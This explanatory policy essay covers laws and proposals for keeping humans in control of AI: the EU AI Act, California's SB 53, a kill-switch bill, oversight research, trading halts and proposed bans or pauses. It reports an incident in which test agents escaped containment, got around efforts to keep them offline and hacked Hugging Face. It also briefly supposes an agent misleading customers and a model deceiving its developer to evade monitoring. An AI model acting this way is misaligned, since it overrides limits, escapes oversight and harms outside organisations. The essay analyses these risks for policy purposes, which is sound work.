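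Insurers price some events that have almost never happened. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, each of which has a long record. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. If experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the fair price of $10 billion of cover ranges from $10 million to $100,000. An insurer might charge every developer the highest price or refuse to sell, and neither would reward developers for being careful.

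The findings from Texas and Michigan therefore apply best to the smaller harms that AI agents already do, such as the break-ins of 2026. If developers had to report these incidents in a common form, insurers could begin to learn which precautions prevent break-ins and set premiums accordingly. That would probably make break-ins rarer, but it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe only if the same precautions also worked against a more capable system. Insurers can't determine that in advance from their records.

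## Can the law keep humans in charge of autonomous systems?

Liability and insurance let a company decide how closely it watches its machines. Some laws instead require human oversight, which means a person has both the duty and the practical ability to understand, correct or stop an autonomous system. Other laws require developers to assess the risk of losing control, report incidents or keep a working off switch.

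### European rules

The most detailed oversight duty is in *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help run a power grid. The maker must design the system so that its overseer can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police and border control.

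These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

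Article 14 would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a test of hacking ability is not on the high-risk list. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories.

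Loss of control is one of four risks that the code's signatories must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, each developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and justifies them to the EU's AI Office. If a model fails the criteria, the developer must add safeguards and assess it again. This uses the developer's knowledge, but it also lets the developer propose the standard by which others will judge it.

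BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can report long after an incident and still meet the deadline. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after linking its agents to it, so a five-day limit would not have brought the news sooner. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

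Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The European Commission says it will usually try "technical compliance dialogues" first. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

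By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, was already on sale, and that the code requires signatories to manage risks during development too. In late November the Commission was still questioning both companies (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and by early December it had announced no fine.

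### American rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The July attack began during this kind of internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

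Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, describes SB 53 as one of the first laws to make developers assess and reduce the risk of losing control. But under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can be reportable without any injury, provided that the developer wasn't testing for that behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not for tampering with logs, so the July attack may have been reportable. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is for unfair competition and public nuisance, so it may never resolve whether the attack had to be reported.

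New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a stronger proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

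| Rule | Largest penalty | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Starts December 2027 | No |
| EU rules for the most capable models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force, with inquiries under way | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force | Possibly |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts January 2027 | Possibly, if it happened again |
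| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day for defying an order | Not passed | Doubtful |

For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, while California's would be $1 million, or 18 minutes of revenue. SB 53 therefore depends less on its fines than on the embarrassment of breaking a published promise and the evidence such promises give people who sue.

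### Would a kill switch have helped?

OpenAI could already shut its agents down in July, but it took 11 days to find them, and a better shutdown switch would not have shortened that time. The bill's duty to report incidents might help more, because a company that has to report is more likely to investigate.

The bill would probably not have covered the July attack in any case. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to models that a company makes available to others, which OpenAI never did with its research model. The drafters can't have had the attack in mind, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced the attack. A court might hold that the exclusion ends once an agent leaves the controlled environment, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill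 doesn't define "structured testing". Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence about agents that escape during testing.

For models on the market, the bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that flatters users when its developer wanted frank answers could qualify. Companies might then file thousands of trivial reports, making the few alarming ones hard to find.

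Opponents also have reason to worry about an official who can turn off software that hospitals and banks rely on. The Secretary would have five days to answer a request for reconsideration, which is a long time for a hospital to go without its booking system. The bill partly addresses this by telling the Secretary to consider slower steps, such as limiting a model or returning customers to an earlier version. Foreign governments object that an order from Washington could cut off models their citizens use. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the State Department had asked its diplomats to push back against talk of an American kill switch.

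In August, Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill by the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A kill switch would be useful against a model that serves millions of customers, but it can't stop a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

### What makes human control meaningful?

A stop button is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. Article 36, a British group campaigning against autonomous weapons, had this in mind when it began to demand "meaningful human control" in 2013. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say this requires people to understand how a system makes decisions and to be able to correct it effectively when it drifts from its goals or creates serious risks. They also cite a definition under which a person must be able to make an informed choice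 soon enough to affect the result.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard of human control in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities and accepts responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires someone to watch the system all the time. A delivery robot could meet both if it stopped for a child as reliably as its makers would want, and someone at the company knew how it would behave in a crowded street and accepted responsibility for it.

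Governments agree more on the ideal of human control than on what it means in practice. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and isn't part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but did not understand what the agents were doing, so they had only one of the two parts of meaningful control. They also had little time to check each action. The 17,600 actions against Hugging Face came about 12 seconds apart, and a person who spent one minute checking each would have needed 37 working days.

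### How well do people oversee machines?

Psychologists found automation bias long before modern AI. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft, some with the help of a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to point out certain events, the students using it noticed 59% of them, while students working without it noticed 97% of the same events.

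Experts catch more of an AI system's mistakes than students do, but still too few. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly.

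Those results matter for the EU's rule that two people must confirm a match. If each checker independently missed 54% of the machine's errors, both would miss only 29%. But the checkers see the same wrong answer, so they will tend to make the same mistake and together miss more than 29%.

Article 14 relies on overseers staying aware of the danger, but even trained overseers can be misled. A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of them received advice from a language model with errors planted in three of six cases. Their diagnoses were about 73% accurate, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it did not eliminate the problem.

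Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Doctors at four Polish centres found growths in the bowel in 28% of examinations before they began using AI to spot them, and in 22% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported this in 2025, but they compared two periods instead of running an experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

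In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued from earlier evidence that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the person overseeing it, who then takes the blame when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before using an algorithm.

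That proposal has held up better than the claim that people can't oversee machines. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Oversight is therefore most useful where the overseer still has knowledge the machine lacks. The best argument against oversight follows from the same finding: as machines improve, a person with the power to overrule them will more often turn a right answer into a wrong one. A law that had kept human drivers in Waymo's cars would probably have caused injuries.

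Human oversight has purposes besides improving average accuracy. A human reviewer who makes a thousand loan decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they would stop a machine that had begun to approve loans to itself. Experiments on routine errors provide little evidence about whether people would catch something so rare.

Regulators could test directly whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments on real overseers. The experiments are informative but cost more than checklists, which may reveal little about whether oversight works. Airports already do something in between by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and counting how many the screeners catch. A regulator could similarly require companies to plant errors in an AI system's output. Planting 100 errors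 would measure the overseers' success rate to within about 10 percentage points.

### When an agent does the regulated work

Much regulation assumes a human is in control even where it never mentions oversight. In British finance, a senior manager is personally accountable for a part of the business and can be punished for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. Suppose a manager at a bank gives an agent the goal of selling loans, and the agent, without being told to, misleads customers because it finds that this sells more.

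Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that rules holding a manager responsible for a breach depend on the manager knowing the risks and being able to control them. An AI agent weakens both conditions because it can change its plan as it goes, bring in other agents and act before anyone has reviewed the decision. The explanation it gives afterwards may not be the real one. The manager could truthfully say that no reasonable step would have prevented the breach.

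The knowledge that might have helped is spread among several companies. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it. A smaller company that adapted the model for lending may know neither very well. Some risks arise only when their products are combined, so nobody knows about them until the agent is in use.

Reed and colleagues propose extending regulation to those suppliers. The bank would remain primarily responsible, and each supplier would answer for what it knew, controlled and could have prevented. The researchers also want regulators to act while systems are running, because inspecting records afterwards is too slow. Microsoft funded the research, though a rule covering suppliers would apply to Microsoft too.

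Sharing responsibility lets each company blame the others, and a regulator would have to work through their contracts before it could punish anyone. A simpler rule would treat everything the agent does as the bank's own act, even if nobody could have foreseen it. A United Nations model law on automated contracts, which Reed and colleagues cite, does roughly this. It holds the user to a deal its system makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised the system was doing something unintended. Treating the agent's acts as the bank's would give banks a strong reason to demand information from suppliers, and large banks could probably get it. A small lender that depends on one of a few AI companies has much less bargaining power, so it needs the regulator to demand the information instead.

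### Limits that work at machine speed

Trading programs act too fast for people to supervise, so stock exchanges have decided in advance when trading must stop. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as trading programs sold to one another, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9% on the day. At 2:45 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, too short a time for any official to consider the evidence and make a decision. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to recover.

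American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares. People choose the thresholds months or years ahead, and computers apply them. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, when investors sold shares because they feared the effects of the pandemic.

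A badly chosen threshold for halting trading can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Because the thresholds were so close, investors who saw the first halt hurried to sell before the second. The market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities dropped the system.

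Trading firms have their own limits in addition to those set by exchanges. Since 2011, American brokers have needed automatic controls that block orders above a set size or value. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Although the rule was sound, no one had checked that Knight followed it, and regulators later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

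An AI developer could set similar limits on how much money an agent may spend, how many outside computers it may contact, or how long it may run without a person's approval. A test environment could shut down automatically as soon as any agent reached the internet. In July 2026 the agents got online three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a working shutdown would have prevented the attack.

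The comparison with exchanges has limits. Every trade passes through an exchange, and a computer can check the price because it is a single number. By contrast, nobody sees everything an agent does, and a harmful action can look like an ordinary one. Trading programs also don't look for ways around a halt, whereas OpenAI's agents got around the company's attempts to keep them offline.

Limiting the computing an agent can use may work better. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out that the most capable agents have to send each step of their reasoning to one of a few cloud providers. Those companies could count the steps and cut off an agent that exceeded its allowance, wherever it had gone on the internet. This would not work for smaller models that run on their owners' machines.

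### When every delegation is lawful

Automatic limits react to events, and a gradual loss of control might happen without any. Suppose a city lets AI draft its planning decisions, then lets officials approve them in batches, then stops replacing officials who retire. Each step is legal and saves money. Nobody is injured, so nobody can sue, and there is no incident to report. Yet steps like these might lead institutions to rely on people less and less.

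Some of this is already happening on a small scale. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and concluded that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally hand over authority. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been supervising differently rather than simply paying less attention.

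The law can reserve certain offices for people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be natural persons. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they control who holds the title more than who makes the decisions. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for it. A country could also do the reverse and appoint a human minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends.

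EU data protection law goes further by reserving some decisions for humans. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender might try to get around this by having an employee approve each computer-generated score. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this workaround by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

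Without such a test, a reserved decision can become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If the law had required 10 minutes for each of those rejections, Cigna would have needed about 150 full-time doctors. A minimum time per case, or a maximum number of cases per person, would make human judgment much harder to fake, but companies would lobby against either rule because of the cost.

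Another response, suggested by Kulveit and colleagues, is to limit what AI systems may own. Without legal personhood they can own nothing, but an AI system can run a company that owns property. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a firm, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. A legislature could prevent such arrangements by requiring every company to have a human owner with the power to replace its management. Humans would then legally own the wealth, but an owner could still leave every decision to the AI system for decades.

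Governments could also require organisations to remain able to do the work they hand over to AI. Since 2025, EU law has required banks to have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A bank can comply by planning to switch to another supplier, so it needn't keep anyone who could do the work. A stricter rule would have courts, tax offices and hospitals run part of their work without AI for a few days each year and publish the results. It would be tolerable for a tax office to take twice as long without AI, but if it could not assess anyone's tax, legislators would know that it could no longer stop using AI, probably while there was still time to train people.

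No country has tried such a rule for AI, or measured whether reserving offices and decisions for people slows a gradual loss of human control. Reserving everything would give up most of what AI offers, so a legislature would have to choose what to reserve. The best candidates are decisions that determine whether people can reverse all the others, such as making laws, judging disputes over elections, commanding soldiers and police, and changing the limits on AI. These are few compared with the millions of claims and applications that offices process, so having people make them slowly would give up relatively little.

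## When should a technology be forbidden before it has done harm?

People can oversee a machine only while they can still correct it, and courts can award damages only after someone has suffered a loss, so neither helps much if the first serious failure is permanent. Some people therefore want governments to forbid the most dangerous AI systems before anyone has built them or proved how dangerous they would be. They usually justify this with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious risk before there is proof of harm.

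### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version allows officials to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require them to, and they must still consider the cost. Few people object to it, but it leaves most hard decisions open.

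The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, if people do not fully understand the harm an activity might do, the activity "should not proceed". An AI developer would then have to show that a model was safe before training it, and could not train it if the evidence was inconclusive.

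In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a regulator blocks a new drug because nobody has ruled out a fatal side effect, patients may die of the disease it would have treated. A rule against any step not proven safe therefore forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein has also argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, as many opponents of nuclear power overlooked coal smoke.

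This objection is decisive against a rule meant for every risk, but weak against a rule for a particular kind of product. Most countries already make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. The rule has drawbacks, but it doesn't paralyse anyone, because the law settles who must prove what and which evidence counts. Many defenders of precaution also want a milder rule than the one Sunstein attacks. America Magazine's *In Harm's Way*, a critical review of one of Sunstein's books, describes the principle as protecting people from pollutants before scientists completely understand how those pollutants do harm, which is close to the Rio version.

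Sunstein accepts some precaution. *Paralyzing Principle* compares it to insurance, which can be worth buying against even a small chance of complete disaster. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) limits the principle to catastrophes and recommends precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely but enormous disaster. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can put a probability on the disaster, so its expected loss can't be calculated. A cautious person might then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

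Comparing options by their worst outcomes appeals to people who fear losing control of AI, but it can bring back the paralysis, because opponents of a ban can describe a catastrophe too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Anyone choosing between those two disasters will want to know which is more likely, although the method was supposed to work without that estimate.

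### What is waiting worth?

Irreversible harm gives governments a separate reason for caution. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, Sunstein (2006) advises them in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* to buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, the buyer of an option pays for the right to decide after learning more. By postponing a dam, for example, a government can learn more before deciding whether to flood a valley it couldn't restore.

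Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, deploying it causes an irreversible loss of 100 units and yields no benefit.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
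| Wait one period, learn nothing, then deploy | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting is worth 9 if people learn the truth, because they give up one period's benefit but avoid the loss. If they learn nothing, their best option after waiting is to abandon the technology and get 0, so they should have deployed at once.

Waiting one period to learn the truth is worthwhile when:

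chance of danger × size of the loss > chance of safety × benefit lost by waiting

In the example, waiting one period gives up 9 to save 10. The comparison would be the same if the technology lasted 50 periods, because waiting would still give up only one of them. But if learning the truth took two periods, waiting would give up 18 to save 10.

The case for waiting also depends on how well people can test. If a test passed every safe technology and caught nine out of ten dangerous ones, waiting for it and deploying whatever passed would still leave a 1% chance of losing 100. Waiting would then be worth 9 − 1 = 8, no better than deploying now. If the loss were 1,000, deploying now would be worth −82 and deploying after the test −1, so the test would be too weak to justify deployment at any date. A pause on AI that might escape human control therefore makes sense only if tests become much better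 or people are willing to go without the technology for good.

Irreversibility matters as much as the size of the harm. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 20, deploying it now would be worth 16 and would be better than waiting.

### How fast should adoption be?

The example treats deployment as one decision for a whole society. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) lets each sector adopt a new technology at a different time. In the model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at some unknown date, and some of the sectors using it by then will be unable to return to the old technology.

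People grow more confident that a technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 3.5%. The best policy for society is to let sectors adopt the technology gradually as confidence grows, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. For instance, a translation service might adopt it at once and a power grid later. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

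Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly when the damage it could do is large and proportional to its productivity. Suppose a disaster would do 1 unit of damage in its first year, the yearly damage would then grow at the same rate as the technology, and people discount future losses by 5% a year. The total damage, discounted to today, is 1 ÷ (5% − growth rate). That is about 33 units at 2% growth and 100 units at 4%. Adopting a year sooner still gains only about a year's benefit, so people have more reason to learn about the faster-improving technology before they commit to it.

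The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with productivity. This is plausible for hacking or loss of control, because a more capable system could do more harm. It is less plausible for mistakes such as bad medical advice, which should become rarer as systems improve.

Companies that don't pay for all the damage a technology causes will adopt it too fast. A single tax on every use would help, but it generally isn't enough, because it discourages using the technology for translation as much as for running a power grid. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the recommended policy as a tax plus restrictions on particular sectors.

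The argument for delay depends on people learning while they wait. Gans (2024) points out that they may learn mainly by using the technology, in which case slow adoption also slows the discovery of harm. Faster adoption can then be better, especially if people can reverse it. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this, because outsiders learned a good deal from it about how agents escape from tests, but people can learn from accidents only if they can recover from them.

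A regulator seldom knows how quickly developers will learn about a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), therefore looked for the policy that does best under the worst possible learning process. A fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments together achieve this. They compare this policy to regulatory sandboxes, which let a company try out a product on a limited scale. A quota works well when harm depends on the number of users, as it does for a new kind of loan, but offers less protection against a system that could do enormous harm from a single laboratory.

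### How much risk is worth accepting?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Society chooses how many years to use it, then stops and keeps the standard of living it has reached. It should continue as long as:

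value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. Under a more cautious assumption, a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction has an upper limit. The table applies the rule to three levels of yearly risk.

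| Yearly risk of extinction | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years of AI, 50% total risk | 11 years of AI, 5% total risk |
| 1% | 40 years of AI, 33% total risk | 4.5 years of AI, 4% total risk |
| 2% | No use of AI | No use of AI |

With log utility and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people would use the technology until they were about 55 times as rich, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. By comparison, American income per person only doubled over the past 40 years, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. With a risk aversion of 2, people would stop using the technology after less than five years. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should never start using it, whichever of the two assumptions holds.

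Jones finds an exception to the cautious result. If AI also makes people live much longer, even cautious people may accept a large risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. Halving everyone's yearly chance of death would double life expectancy. A person who cared only about life expectancy would accept almost a 50% chance of dying immediately in exchange. That calculation leaves out people not yet born, whom extinction would also deprive of life, so a society that cares about future generations should accept far less risk.

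The simplest version also assumes that the risk stays the same whatever researchers do, and that the economy doesn't grow without AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same main title, *The AI Dilemma*, relaxes both assumptions. It allows for pauses in which people work on safety. It also shows that when the economy grows from other sources, people give up less by going without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

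Under log utility, the model's optimal period of AI use is 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and zero if it is 2%. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a legislator can't base a policy on the table. But the model helps explain why people who agree about the danger can disagree about a ban. Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich countries richer has little reason to accept the risk, while someone who expects it to cure cancer has much more.

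### What current proposals would forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be built safely and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is one sentence long and leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

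Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would last until a new federal agency had written rules and set up reviews of models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and that the bill faced long odds in Congress.

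Amodei (2026) opposes both a ban and a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws to slow it. These laws would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a model's release and even its training inside the company. Legislators would also set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

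The most novel part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duration | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI far better than people at nearly every mental task | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
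| Sanders–Casar ban | AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Permanent | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI development | Until an agency is working | Rules and model reviews in place |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | 60–90 days at first | The time runs out, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's power to block | A model whose safety lags behind its abilities | No fixed limit | Safety and security catch up |

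These proposals differ most in what would lift their restrictions. The statement and Amodei's proposed power to block both make progress depend on evidence of safety, which gives developers a reason to produce it. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once an agency had rules and a review process, even if no one yet knew how to make advanced AI safe. The permanent ban would remain in place whatever evidence developers produced.

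The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill partly for this reason, although he accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would still allow narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that people could control them. This is a strong precautionary rule in Sunstein's sense, but like drug approval, it covers a limited class of products. No test is yet good enough to provide that assurance, so for now the rule might work much like a ban.

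### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

A waiting period mainly preserves the chance to forbid a technology later, so its value depends on what people learn before it ends. Embedded inspectors and compulsory tests, which Amodei also wants, could help them learn more in that time. If nobody learned anything during the 60 days, the developer could start using the model on day 61 with the danger unchanged.

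The delay would also be shorter than the wait, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research with the old model's help, but only 60 with the new one's. After a 60-day wait, half the work is done, and the new model finishes the rest in 30 days. The whole project takes 90 days instead of 60, so a 60-day wait causes a 30-day delay. More generally, if the wait ends before the work does:

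delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would cause a 54-day delay. The rule therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is desirable in a speed limit.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future ones more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

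Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a point of no return, a voluntary 14-day wait for each would delay it by only 84 days. Häggström generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 42 days. On Häggström's assumption, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would add 360 to 540 days, which is long enough for some useful safety research but not for a field to mature. The voluntary wait by itself is therefore little more than a trial of the idea. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop without waiting for its competitors, though they may not follow.

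### The cures that a pause would delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most personal case against delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

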